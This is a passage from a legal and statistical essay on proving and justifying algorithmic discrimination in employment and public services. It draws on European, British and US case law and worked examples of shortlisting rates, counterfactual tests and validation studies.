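The judge found indirect discrimination. The score did not take into account the reason for an absence. Clifford Chance reports that she considered this deliberate, because Deliveroo already made exceptions for certain injuries and for technical faults such as an app crash. The company had to pay the unions €50,000 in damages, according to mind (2021).

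Deliveroo also told the court that it had stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020 and asked the judge to close the case. She refused because the unions wanted damages and a finding about the old system. Similarly, an employer that replaces its model after a complaint would still need evidence about the model that made the decision.

Deliveroo lost the dispute, but disclosing more of its records could have settled it in the company's favor if, as the company claimed, riders lost no points for late cancellations. If riders did lose points whatever their reason for cancelling, the records would have confirmed the unions' case.

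### Comparing outcomes by group

The employer in the shortlisting example can offer much better evidence than a denial, because it can analyse its records and run the model again. The simplest test compares the outcomes for men and women, but here the result counts against the employer, because the shortlisting rates of 30% and 21% started the dispute.

Equal shortlisting rates would have been good evidence against a claim that the model as a whole disadvantaged women, but they would not have ruled out direct discrimination. Suppose the women who applied were better qualified on average, and a model that ignored sex would have shortlisted 36% of them. If the actual model deducted points for being female, it could lower the women's rate to 30%, the same as the men's, and 60 women would have lost their places because of their sex. An audit that checks sex and race separately can also miss a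 model that does badly only for Black women.

A deployer may not know which groups its applicants belong to. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines this problem in the Dutch student finance agency's fraud checks, which fell disproportionately on students with a non-European migration background. It recommends an unsupervised method that looks for clusters of similar people whom a system treats worse, without using data on their ethnicity. Such a cluster can show investigators where to look. But finding no such cluster would be weak evidence that ethnic groups fared equally, because members of a disadvantaged group may be spread across many clusters.

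Tests like these can also help the claimant. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes monitoring a system's outputs as a suitable way to obtain the evidence that shifts the burden of proof.

### Comparing similar applicants

The employer may do better by comparing men and women with similar qualifications. Suppose the model gives a lot of weight to a technical certificate, which 600 of the men and 400 of the women hold:

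| Applicants | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Men's rate | Women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 280 of 600 | 180 of 400 | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| Without certificate | 20 of 400 | 30 of 600 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 30.0% | 21.0% |

Among certificate holders, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates is 1.7 percentage points, or about half a standard error. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 60% of the time. Among the other applicants there is no gap. If the model had shortlisted women at the men's rate within each row, it would have shortlisted about 217 women instead of 210. So of the 90 more men than women shortlisted, about 83 are due to the difference in who holds the certificate, and about seven to the gap between male and female holders.

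This is useful evidence against a direct claim. If the model deducted points for being female, it would normally do so for women with certificates too, and they did almost as well as the men. But the comparison doesn't prove there was no deduction. With samples of this size, a 95% confidence interval for the gap among certificate holders runs from about 5 percentage points in women's favour to 8 against them, and 8 percentage points would be 32 women. A tribunal does not require certainty, but an employer should not present "no significant difference" as "no difference". The women with certificates might also have had more experience than the men, in which case equal treatment would have put them ahead.

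The certificate comparison helps the employer much less against an indirect claim, because it shows how the disadvantage arose. The model shortlisted 46% of certificate holders and 5% of everyone else, and fewer women had the certificate. The women's complaint would then be about the weight the model gives to the certificate, and the employer would have to justify that weight.

Sargeant and Magnusson object to aiming for equal rates, even among similar people, because groups can differ in ways that legitimately matter to a decision. They would instead compare the model's errors, where the error for each person is the model's estimated probability minus the true probability. Their standard, conditional estimation parity, requires the average error to be the same for each protected group among people who are alike in legitimate respects.

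For example, suppose half of the certificate holders of each sex would do well in the job, but the model puts the men's average chance at 50% and the women's at 44%, underrating the women by six points. The standard identifies a real wrong, but an employer would struggle to prove that it had met the standard, because nobody observes a person's true probability and the employer never learns how the 1,490 people it turned down would have performed.

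### Changing the protected characteristic

In a direct discrimination claim, the legal question is whether the claimant would have had the same result but for her sex. A test of her own application comes closest to answering it. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a credit case in which a Finnish tribunal had this kind of evidence. A bank's scoring system gave applicants points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, first language, age and area, and did not take income into account. The bank refused a man credit for an online purchase, and the evidence showed that he would have got it if he had been a woman. The tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine to enforce its order.

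The bank's system took sex as an input, so changing it was easy. A CV model may have no field for sex, but a CV usually reveals it through a name, a school or a women's sports club. Suppose the claimant scored 61, against a cut-off of 65, and the employer runs her CV again with a man's name. If the score is still 61, the name alone made no difference. But if the employer then replaces her girls' school with an equivalent boys' school and the score rises to 66, that is strong evidence for her claim of direct discrimination.

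A test that finds no difference in scores covers only the details the employer changed. The model might still penalise something the employer did not think to change, such as a writing style more common among women. However, the employer should not change everything that differs between men and women on average. If it deletes a two-year career break and the score rises to 67, this shows that the model penalises breaks. A man with the same break might lose just as many points, so this would point to indirect discrimination. To test for direct discrimination, the employer should keep the break and change the details that indicate the applicant's sex. If the man's version scores 64 and the woman's 61, the model penalises her break more than his.

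The test is more convincing if the employer runs it on all 2,000 applications and reports how many results change, as well as the average change in score. The average change can be zero even if some women lost points and others gained them. The claimant's own result still matters most, because a penalty that affected only her would be enough for her claim but would barely change the average.

### When a proxy makes discrimination direct

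In Britain and the EU, an employer cannot rebut a direct discrimination claim merely by showing that the model never received the applicant's sex. Using a feature that correlates with a protected characteristic (a proxy) can be direct discrimination if the two correspond closely enough. Sargeant and Magnusson report that British courts look for an "exact correspondence" and have found one in pregnancy and a statutory retirement age that differed for men and women. Kelly-Lyth (2023) argues in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* that a model also discriminates directly if it gives a lower score for a girls' school than for a boys' school.

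Kelly-Lyth quotes two other scholars, Gerards and Xenidis, who point out that the EU's Court of Justice has not said whether the overlap must be nearly 100% or whether 80% or 90% would be enough.

A percentage would be of little use unless the court also said what it measured. Courts treat a rule against pregnant applicants as sex discrimination even though it leaves most women unaffected, and practically everyone it excludes is a woman. The relevant percentage therefore seems to be the protected group's share of the people excluded, rather than the proportion of the protected group that the rule excludes. By that measure, lacking the certificate is a poor proxy for sex, since 600 of the 1,000 applicants without it are women and 400 are men.

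The certificate could still cause trouble for the employer. Kelly-Lyth, who developed the argument with Adams-Prassl and Binns, thinks that a model can also discriminate directly by learning the bias of the people whose decisions it copies. If managers used to prefer men, and a model trained on their choices learned to favour whatever those men had in common, she would treat this as an automated version of a manager's unconscious bias, even if the correlation with sex was not exact. She would extend direct discrimination to some face recognition. If a system works less well for Black women because its training data included too few of them, she finds it "artificial" to deny that they suffer a disadvantage on grounds of race and sex. On that view, a university that failed to rebut a claim like Pocornie's could not then try to justify the software.

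Mezei and Träger, however, consider direct discrimination relatively rare in AI and indirect discrimination much more common. Kelly-Lyth acknowledges that the boundary between the two is hard to draw. Speaking slowly might predict good sales figures, for example, but perhaps only because clients prefer men and men speak more slowly.

Her argument is convincing where someone can trace a model's preference to biased past decisions. It would go too far if it covered every model trained on human choices, because few sets of past decisions are free of bias and employers would have no chance to justify any of these models. The employer would need to find out how the model learned to value the certificate. If the model copied managers who had favoured men, the near-equal rates among certificate holders would not fully answer the claim of direct discrimination. If it learned from later job performance,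 measured without the managers' opinions, the claim is probably one of indirect discrimination, and the employer would have to show that the certificate deserves so much weight.

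## Justifying a disadvantage by proportionality

If the heavy weight on the certificate is indirect discrimination, the employer in the shortlisting example can still win in a European or British court by justifying the weight. It has to prove that it had a legitimate aim, that the weight was a suitable and necessary means to that aim, and that the harm to women was not excessive compared with the benefit. Lawyers call this test proportionality, and the employer loses if its evidence fails on any of these points.

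The test goes back to a dispute over a company pension. The German department store Bilka paid pensions to part-timers only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 years out of 20. Karin Weber von Hartz had not, and she argued that the rule mostly hurt women. Bilka answered that it wanted to discourage part-time work, because part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. In 1986 the Court of Justice told the German courts to accept the rule only if it met "a real need on the part of the undertaking" and was appropriate and necessary for meeting that need.

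### A legitimate aim

The need has to be the employer's own, so a vendor's article about the benefits of automated recruitment cannot prove that need. If the employer's stated aim is efficiency, it could show, for example, that reading 2,000 CVs at six minutes each takes 200 hours, or five weeks of one recruiter's time, and that it had a month to fill the posts.

Kelly-Lyth thinks a court is unlikely to accept automation introduced purely to save money, and cites Court of Justice rulings that refused to let employers justify discrimination on the ground that it was cheaper. In Britain, the Court of Appeal held in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020) that wanting to save money is not a legitimate aim, but that needing to live within a budget can be.

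Even a well-documented need for efficiency explains only why nobody read every CV. The employer could have saved the same 200 hours by drawing 510 names at random, which would on average have put 255 women on the shortlist. It used a model because it also wanted good staff, so that second aim has to justify the disadvantage.

Vendors often describe the second aim as predictive accuracy. Philipp Hacker, a law professor whose work Kelly-Lyth discusses, suggests that a model's predictive task will often supply the legitimate aim. That is reasonable if the model predicts who will do the job well, but a model can also accurately predict something the employer has no good reason to want. Kelly-Lyth gives the example of "culture fit", where a court could decide that an employer selecting for it is just keeping its workforce the way it is.

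An employer can avoid this problem by stating its aim in terms of the work, such as reducing faulty installations. The UK Supreme Court accepted in *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012) that an employer may formulate its aim after the event. A memo written before the employer bought the system would still be more convincing.

### Suitability

A practice is suitable if it actually helps to achieve the aim. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the British government defended a rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that fewer women than men met. The government argued that the rule encouraged employers to hire, but the Court of Justice held that "mere generalisations" to this effect were not enough. The House of Lords later accepted the government's justification, but governments have wide discretion in social policy that private employers lack.

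The Court of Justice was stricter with a company. CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity supplier, hung the meters in a mostly Roma district on poles six or seven metres high, but put them below two metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter. CHEZ said that people there tampered with meters and stole electricity. In its 2015 judgment the court accepted fraud prevention as a legitimate aim, but said that CHEZ could not rely on the tampering being "common knowledge". The company had to prove that tampering had happened in that district and was still a serious risk.

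An employer that says only that "AI predicts performance better than recruiters do" is making an unsupported claim, as CHEZ did. As evidence, the employer would need a validation study showing that people with high scores did better in these jobs than people with low scores.

Scholars disagree about whether good predictions are enough or the employer must also explain them. Hacker sees no duty to explain why a factor is relevant if the model predicts well. Kelly-Lyth concedes that courts may have decided cases this way, but finds nothing in the legislation that requires it. She cites the American scholar Michael Selmi, who doubts that a US court would accept an unexplained correlation from an algorithm that may have learned from biased data.

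Whether a correlation is enough without an explanation should depend on what the model predicts. If certificate holders make fewer faulty installations, and someone counted the faults, the correlation is good evidence even if nobody knows the reason for it. If certificate holders get better ratings from their managers, the correlation could come from the managers' preferences, and the employer should have to explain why the certificate matters.

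A French dispute raises the question of what to measure when one group is overrepresented among the highest risk scores. CNAF, the national family benefits fund, uses a risk score to choose which households to check for overpayments. According to a document on its ethics committee's work, published by CNAF (2025), lone-parent families accounted for 27% of long, large overpayments but 49% of the highest 1% of scores under a 2018 model. Most lone parents are women. La Quadrature du Net, one of the claimants, reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that by January 2026, 25 organisations were asking France's highest administrative court to ban the score, and that the French rights ombudsman had told the court the score was discriminatory.

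A group whose risk is moderately higher than average can be heavily overrepresented among the very highest scores even if every score is correct, so the difference between 27% and 49% does not prove that the score is wrong. The results of the checks would be better evidence. Suppose CNAF checks 1,000 of the highest-scoring households, of which 490 are lone-parent families. If it finds large overpayments in 30% of the lone-parent families and 30% of the others, the score is equally reliable for both. If it finds them in 20% of the lone-parent families and 40% of the others, the score overstates lone parents' risk, and CNAF would struggle to defend it as a way of finding overpayments.

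A deployer can also fail this step by applying a practice inconsistently, as the Court of Justice suggested in its December 2025 judgment on Danish public housing. The Danish law applies to estates with problems such as high unemployment where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have been more than half of the residents for five years. Landlords there must reduce family public housing to 40% of all homes. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest December 2025* (2026) describes how one housing association sold 136 homes and terminated 17 leases. Estates with similar problems but fewer such residents do not have to reduce their family public housing.

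The court left the final decision to the Danish judges. According to *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (de Vries and Ganty, 2026), it left them very little room to find anything other than direct discrimination. The court also explained how to assess a justification if they found otherwise. Integration was a legitimate aim in principle, but the Danish judges would have to check whether the law pursued it "in a consistent and systematic manner" when it left out other estates with the same problems.

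The employer in the example could face a similar objection if it calls the certificate essential but a third of its current technicians do not have one, or if its recruiters accept uncertified candidates whom colleagues recommend. Personnel records and logs of overridden scores would show this, so the employer should check them before making the argument.

### Necessity

The court next asks whether the deployer could have achieved its aim just as effectively with less harm. In CHEZ, the Bulgarian equality commission had pointed out that other electricity companies no longer hung meters out of reach and used other methods to prevent tampering. Competitors' practices are useful evidence for a claimant because it is hard to call a measure necessary if competitors manage without it.

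British courts ask whether the practice was *reasonably* necessary, a formula Lady Hale used in *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2012). Homer, a retired police officer in his early sixties, worked as a legal adviser for a police database. His employer introduced a new pay structure that required a law degree for the top grade. He could not have finished a part-time degree before he had to retire at 65. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the tribunal had not properly separated whether the requirement was appropriate from whether it was reasonably necessary.

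For a shortlisting model, the alternative may be a human recruiter. Kelly-Lyth imagines an employer that replaces its managers' ratings, which are lower for women than for men, with a model that also scores women lower, but by less. If the model is accurate and there is no option with less bias, she thinks the employer can probably justify using it. A second employer that keeps its biased managers and does nothing else, although a better model is available, might fail at this step. She doesn't expect courts to make employers buy a particular model, because they could instead train their managers or give the managers' ratings less weight.

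An employer can therefore reasonably argue that its model is less biased than people, but Hacker would rightly require the reduction in bias to be verifiable. If recruiters shortlisted 28% of men and 16% of women the year before, their selection-rate ratio was 0.57, so the model's ratio of 0.70 is an improvement. An employer that kept no figures on its recruiters can't make this comparison. Even if the model improves on the recruiters, another model or cut-off might have done better.

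Kelly-Lyth adds that a justified practice can stop being justified. An employer's evidence that it bought the least biased model available three years ago doesn't show that the model is still the least biased available.

### The balance between harm and benefit

Finally, the court weighs the harm to the group against the importance of the aim. De Vries and Ganty note that the Court of Justice has not often taken this step in discrimination cases. It did so in CHEZ, where it considered that the high meters stigmatised a whole district and kept residents from checking their bills, and again in the case on the Danish estates. According to the passages reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), a court must check that the aim is important enough to match the seriousness of the interference, and losing one's home is "a most extreme form of interference".

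Hacker sees little left to weigh once a deployer has chosen the least discriminatory option, since the two sides' interests no longer conflict. But the necessity step removes only alternatives that work equally well, and many alternatives cost something. Suppose the employer had set the cut-off at 60 instead of 65, and this would have added 90 men and 130 women:

| Cut-off | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Selection-rate ratio | People to interview |
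|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 510 |
| 60 | 390 | 340 | 0.87 | 730 |

The 220 extra interviews take 165 hours at 45 minutes each. The lower cut-off is therefore less effective at saving time, so the higher one could pass the necessity step. But the lower cut-off would also give 130 more women an interview, including the claimant, who scored 61. A court could find that 165 hours is a small burden compared with that benefit, particularly if the employer is large and the jobs are good ones.

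To respond, the employer needs evidence of what the hours would have cost and how people with scores of 60 to 64 perform. It could also point to anything that reduced the harm, such as a second reading of CVs just below the cut-off or a chance to apply again soon. Losing an interview harms an applicant less than losing a home harms a tenant, so the employer's aim does not have to be as weighty as Denmark's.

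### What exactly has to be justified

Which evidence is relevant depends on the practice the defendant is defending. CHEZ was entitled to protect its meters, but it had to justify hanging them six metres up across an entire district. In *Homer*, the issue was whether existing staff needed a law degree to reach the top grade. Evidence that degrees are useful in legal work would not have shown that they did.

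The claimant in the shortlisting example could challenge the employer's use of any model. The employer would then produce its figures on reading time and on what the recruiters did before. This challenge is the easiest for the employer to answer and the least relevant to her complaint, because she may not object to models in general.

She could challenge the target, the outcome that the vendor trained the model to predict. Suppose it was the rating that managers gave each recruit after a year. Managers rated 60% of past male recruits and 45% of female recruits as good, but 55% of each group met their output quotas. A report showing that the model predicts the ratings accurately would then be weak evidence, because the ratings understate women's work. The employer needs evidence that the target measures how well recruits do the job.

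She could challenge one input, the certificate, whose holders were about nine times as likely to be shortlisted as everyone else. If 70% of past recruits with the certificate passed their probation, against 66% of those without, the difference hardly seems to support such a strong preference. The employer could fairly reply that it probably hired uncertified people only if they were outstanding in other ways, so the figures for recruits may understate how much the certificate matters among ordinary applicants. It could support this by showing which tasks require the certificate and how long an uncertified recruit takes to learn them.

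Or she could challenge the cut-off, in which case the relevant evidence concerns people just above and just below 65. An employer that has never hired anyone below the cut-off has no direct evidence of how such people would have performed.

A claimant who knows nothing about the model will probably challenge it as a whole, which Kelly-Lyth considers a valid "provision, criterion or practice". The civil servants in *Essop* challenged the Home Office's unexplained promotion test in the same way. Lady Hale wrote in that case that an employer need not be ashamed of a practice that turns out to have unequal effects, but that a wise employer monitors those effects and looks for ways to reduce them.

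The employer in the example knows more than the Home Office did. To rebut the claim of direct discrimination, it showed that the certificate accounts for most of the gap between men and women. It can therefore hardly justify the model in general terms without addressing the certificate.

### How equality bodies have applied the test

A deployer should first check that this defence is available. In 2018, the Finnish tribunal classified the bank's credit scoring as direct multiple discrimination (direct discrimination on several grounds at once), rather than a neutral practice with unequal effects, because sex, first language and age were themselves inputs. Assessing credit risk is a legitimate aim and a legal duty for lenders, but that did not justify judging a man with a clean credit record by his group. The conditional fine was €100,000.

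Two 2025 decisions about job advertisements on Facebook came closer to the proportionality test. The campaign group Global Witness posted ads for real jobs in several countries in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men saw 90.9% of the ads for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of the ads for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher. Global Witness and the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had ruled on Robin Pocornie's exams. In Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, their lawyers described Facebook's algorithm as a black box whose workings were not public.

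On 18 February 2025 the Institute found indirect sex discrimination by Meta's Irish company, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe. The outside test was enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. Meta acknowledged that a user's gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and, in the Institute's view, did not refute that this could promote stereotypes. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* summarises the Institute's reasoning that Meta had a duty to monitor how far its algorithm produced stereotyped results and to neutralise them, and had not shown that it did so.

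Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta declined to comment on the decision, which is not binding, though a court hearing the same dispute would have to consider it. In 2023 the company had said that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender. This does not answer the complaint, because Facebook's algorithm decides who sees an ad after the advertiser has chosen its audience. When Global Witness complained to British regulators, a Facebook spokesperson said the system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most, which could at least serve as a legitimate aim.

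Interest would still be hard to use as a justification for job ads. The algorithm learns from clicks, so it can only measure interest in the jobs it shows people, and a woman who never sees an ad for a mechanic cannot click on it. The algorithm's suitability is therefore doubtful, at least without an experiment in which men and women see the same ads equally often. Necessity looks even harder to show, because Dotto reports that Meta had already changed its algorithm for job, housing and credit ads in the United States after lawsuits there. The American version is evidence that a less harmful method was practicable, as the other Bulgarian electricity companies were. Meta could have answered with figures showing that the change made the ads much less useful, or would not work in Europe.

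The French rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, after Global Witness and two French women's organisations filed a complaint based on the same research. The ombudsman gave Meta three months to report how it would make the ads non-discriminatory, according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis. According to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025), Meta rejected the ruling and said it was considering its options.

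The French ombudsman called the discrimination indirect, yet the decision, as quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", which sounds like direct discrimination. If an algorithm uses gender as an input and this changes which jobs people see, the Finnish tribunal's classification seems better. Meta would then have had far less room to argue about interest or usefulness.

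### Whether anyone can prove these things

Ljupcho Grozdanovski argued in the *Common Market Law Review* in 2021 that opaque algorithms may leave both sides unable to prove their case fully. A claimant cannot show why a model disadvantaged her, because she has no access to it. A respondent cannot realistically show that there was no discrimination if it cannot reconstruct how the model reached its results. Discrimination law would then be ineffective for claimants and unfair to respondents. He proposed a right of access to evidence, drawn from both data protection law and equality law, and a wider defence that would let respondents escape liability by proving that the algorithm had developed the bias without human agency.

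Kelly-Lyth replies that existing law can deal with opaque models. Courts have dealt with opaque decisions since *Danfoss*, and a claimant can bring an indirect claim without knowing how a model works. If the employer then cannot explain the model it chose, a court may find that the employer has failed to justify using it. She compares a model to a paper form that deducts five points from anyone who went to a girls' school. The employer is liable for the form, whatever the person adding up the points was thinking.

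She also warns that a defence based on the lack of human agency would raise the kind of questions courts ask about vicarious liability, an employer's responsibility for what its staff do. Someone would have to decide whether a bias came from the model, the vendor's choice of training data or the employer's choice of target, when in most cases it would come from all three.

Kelly-Lyth has the better argument on the defence. Indirect discrimination concerns a practice's effects, and "the model learned this by itself" does not justify making women bear them. Accepting that explanation as a defence would also reward employers for knowing little about their models. If an employer was blameless, it is better to take that into account when deciding the remedy, as British law already does for unintentional indirect discrimination.

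But Grozdanovski's worry about respondents counts somewhat against her suggestion that an unexplained model cannot be justified. An employer may be unable to trace how the model turned a CV into a score of 61 but still be able to prove, from the records of people it hired, that the score predicts good work and that the cut-off is no higher than necessary. Proportionality requires reasons for the practice, and a full account of the model's calculations is only one way to supply them. Justification is harder for a small employer that has hired too few people to test either claim and depends on a vendor that won't share its own results. That employer is in a difficult position, but it chose to use the model to reject 1,490 people without that evidence.

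## Business necessity and validation studies in the United States

An American employer facing a disparate-impact claim must prove that its practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity". In hiring cases the usual proof is a validation study, which industrial psychologists developed for written tests decades before employers used models to score CVs. Courts have argued since the 1970s about how good such a study has to be. In June 2026 the Justice Department took the position that employers mostly don't need one.

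### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

Disparate-impact law began with a dispute at a Duke Power station in North Carolina. Until 1965 the company let Black employees work only in the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require passing scores on two aptitude tests for the other departments, as well as a high school diploma. The 1960 census showed that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do those jobs well without a diploma.

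In *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Duke Power's diploma and test requirements were unlawful, although the trial court had found no discriminatory intent. A practice that excluded Black workers had to be related to job performance, and the company had never seriously studied whether its requirements were.

Four months before the trial in *Albemarle v Moody* (1975), the paper company hired a psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a study comparing employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. Mill officials carried out the study. The scores correlated with the rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others.

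The Supreme Court rejected the study for several reasons besides its patchy results. Nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had used to judge one worker better than another. The study concentrated on jobs near the top of the promotion ladder, although the company used the tests to fill jobs at the bottom. It also covered experienced white workers, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. All of these objections could apply to a vendor's study of an AI score.

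In 1989 the Court made the defence easier in *Wards Cove v Atonio*, which required only that a practice serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way". The practice did not have to be essential, though a "mere insubstantial justification" would still fail. Congress moved the burden of persuasion to the employer in the 1991 Act and declared that it was codifying "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had used them in *Griggs* and its other decisions before *Wards Cove*.

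Those decisions had not used the terms consistently, so courts still differ on how strict the defence is. A federal appeals court read it strictly in *Lanning v SEPTA* (1999). Philadelphia's transit police required applicants to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes, and far fewer women than men passed. The court held that the cut-off had to reflect the minimum needed to do the job successfully, so it was not enough that faster runners made better officers. The transit agency eventually won with evidence that people who passed the run met the standards for particular police tasks 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for people who failed. Under the *Lanning* standard, the employer in the shortlisting example would have to show that someone who scored 61 would probably do the job badly.

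### Three kinds of study

The detailed standards for this evidence are in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the EEOC and three other agencies adopted together. They ask an employer to validate a selection procedure if it has an adverse impact, and they recognise three ways of doing so:

| Kind of validity | What the study has to show | Example for a technician's job |
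|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of how people work | High scorers make fewer faulty installations |
| Content | The test is a representative sample of important parts of the job | Applicants wire a control panel |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well | A puzzle measures spatial reasoning, and other evidence shows that technicians need it |

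Content validity suits tests that resemble the work. In *Lopez v City of Lawrence* (2016), Black and Hispanic police officers challenged an exam for promotion to sergeant. A federal appeals court upheld the finding that Boston had shown a sufficient connection between the exam and what sergeants need to know. But a CV is not a sample of a technician's work. The Guidelines also rule out relying mainly on content validity for traits that testers must infer, such as intelligence or personality.

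Construct validity is harder to establish. If the vendor claims that its model detects conscientiousness, somebody has to show that the score measures conscientiousness and that conscientious people do better in this job. Evidence for the second point usually comes from a criterion-related study, so in practice a model that scores CVs depends on criterion-related evidence.

A criterion-related validation study starts with a job analysis, which identifies what people in the job do and which parts of the work matter most. The researcher then chooses a measure of job performance, called the criterion, and compares it with the selection tool's scores for a representative group. In a predictive study, the employer scores applicants and later measures the performance of those it hires. A concurrent study is quicker because it uses current employees. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection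 Procedures generally accept a relationship that is statistically significant at the 5% level, but they set no minimum correlation that applies to every case.

A small employer may have too few staff for either design. It can join other employers in a cooperative study, or use someone else's study if three conditions hold. The study must meet the Guidelines' standards. Job analyses must show that people in both workplaces perform substantially the same major tasks. The study must also cover whether the procedure is fair to the groups that matter in the borrowing employer's labour market, where such evidence is available.

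A vendor's study of 3,000 broadband installers would therefore be of doubtful use to a firm that repairs boilers, although both call their staff technicians. Under the Guidelines, a test's reputation, its seller's promotional literature and the number of companies using it are also no substitute for evidence of validity. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, advice from Constangy, a law firm that represents employers, recommends checking whether anyone has independently validated an AI system, and warns that claimants will generally pursue the employer that used a tool rather than the company that sold it.

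### What a correlation of 0.20 proves

Suppose the employer in the shortlisting example runs a concurrent study. It has the model score the original CVs of 120 current employees, collects the ratings their managers gave them after a year, and finds a correlation of 0.20. A correlation of 0 would mean that scores and ratings had no straight-line relationship, and 1 would mean that ratings rose in perfect step with scores. With only 120 people, luck could account for part of the result. The usual way to allow for this is to transform the correlation so that its standard error is easy to calculate, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and transform back:

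artanh(0.20) ± 1.96/√(120 − 3) ≈ 0.203 ± 0.181

The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.02 to 0.37. It excludes zero, so the correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. If scores and ratings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 3% of the time.

The relationship is weak, however. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, an employee in the top half of the scores has a 56% chance of a rating in the top half, compared with 44% for an employee in the bottom half. The 56% would be 51% at the low end of the interval and 62% at the high end. An employer filling hundreds of posts may still gain from a small advantage repeated many times. But the study's results are consistent with either a nearly useless score or a moderately useful one, and they provide very little information about any one applicant.

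It also measures only how well the score predicts managers' opinions. Imagine that the 120 employees are 60 men and 60 women. The men average 70 on both the model's score and the manager's rating, and the women average 60 on both. Within each sex, the scores and ratings each have a standard deviation of 10 points and are uncorrelated. The overall correlation is then exactly 0.20. The model would not help distinguish good technicians from bad ones of the same sex, and would look valid only because its scores favored men, as the managers' ratings did.

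A gap of a full standard deviation is large. An employer could check for this pattern by calculating the correlation separately for men and women, but the result would probably be inconclusive. With 60 people in each group, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.43. Counting faulty installations instead of collecting ratings would address the problem more directly.

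The study covers only people the employer hired, which can make the score look less predictive than it is. If the employer mostly hired people with high scores, its employees' scores will be bunched together, which usually lowers the correlation. If scores are twice as spread out among applicants as among employees, the standard statistical correction raises a correlation of 0.20 to 0.38. But the correction assumes that the same straight-line relationship holds for the people the employer turned away, which a study of employees can't test.

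A validation study can also become invalid if the applicants change. For example, if most of them now write their CVs with an AI tool, the wording may no longer distinguish careful workers from careless ones. The employer could check for this by comparing new recruits' scores with their later performance, and should be suspicious if the average score rises sharply but the quality of recruits does not.

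Updating the model creates a less obvious problem, because evidence that supports the old version may not support the new one. If the vendor reports that the new scores correlate 0.90 with the old ones, the new scores' correlation with the ratings could still lie anywhere between −0.25 and 0.61. Even with a correlation of 0.99 between versions, the range would be 0.06 to 0.34. The employer can solve this with little effort by running the new version on the same 120 CVs and repeating the comparison, provided that the vendor did not use those employees' ratings to build the update.

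Despite these gaps, the study is much better evidence than a brochure. The claimant's expert can challenge something definite, and the employer can fix most of the study's weaknesses with better data. But the study does little to justify the cut-off of 65, because a correlation across the whole range of scores does not show that performance drops at any particular point.

### Does a predictive model justify itself?

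Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that the business necessity defence offers little protection against models built from data. On their account, an employer may choose which quality it wants in its staff, as long as that quality matters for the job, and courts treat a practice as job-related if it predicts that quality. Machine learning searches data for whatever predicts a chosen quality, so a competently built model will pass this test even if its correlations reflect past prejudice or discrimination by other people. The claimant can then win only by showing that the correlations are spurious or by finding a better alternative, usually with far less information than the employer has.

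A machine learning model can always find patterns in the data it learned from. If it has more adjustable weights than the 120 employees, it can typically reproduce all their ratings exactly, even when every input is a random number. Only a test on people outside that data can show that the model predicts anything.

In a large data set, statistical significance doesn't settle whether a model is valid either. With 20,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 would be significant, but the score would predict hardly better than a coin toss. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes replacing significance tests with a more flexible judgement of reasonableness. Under its standard, a model is valid if it is based on the essential functions of the job, as identified by a proper job analysis.

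A correlation is also not always enough to meet the legal standard. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court rejected a validation study that had found correlations. If an employer tests its model against a vague rating, it has not shown that the model predicts good work, even if the model predicts the rating well.

The law professor Pauline Kim based her reply on the text of Title VII. The Act forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of a protected characteristic, and a scoring model classifies people. She argued that courts should adapt the business necessity defence to bias that arises from such classification. Because a model is built to find correlations, showing a correlation should not be enough to meet the employer's burden. The employer should have to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively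 meaningful, which includes showing that errors or gaps in the data did not produce the result.

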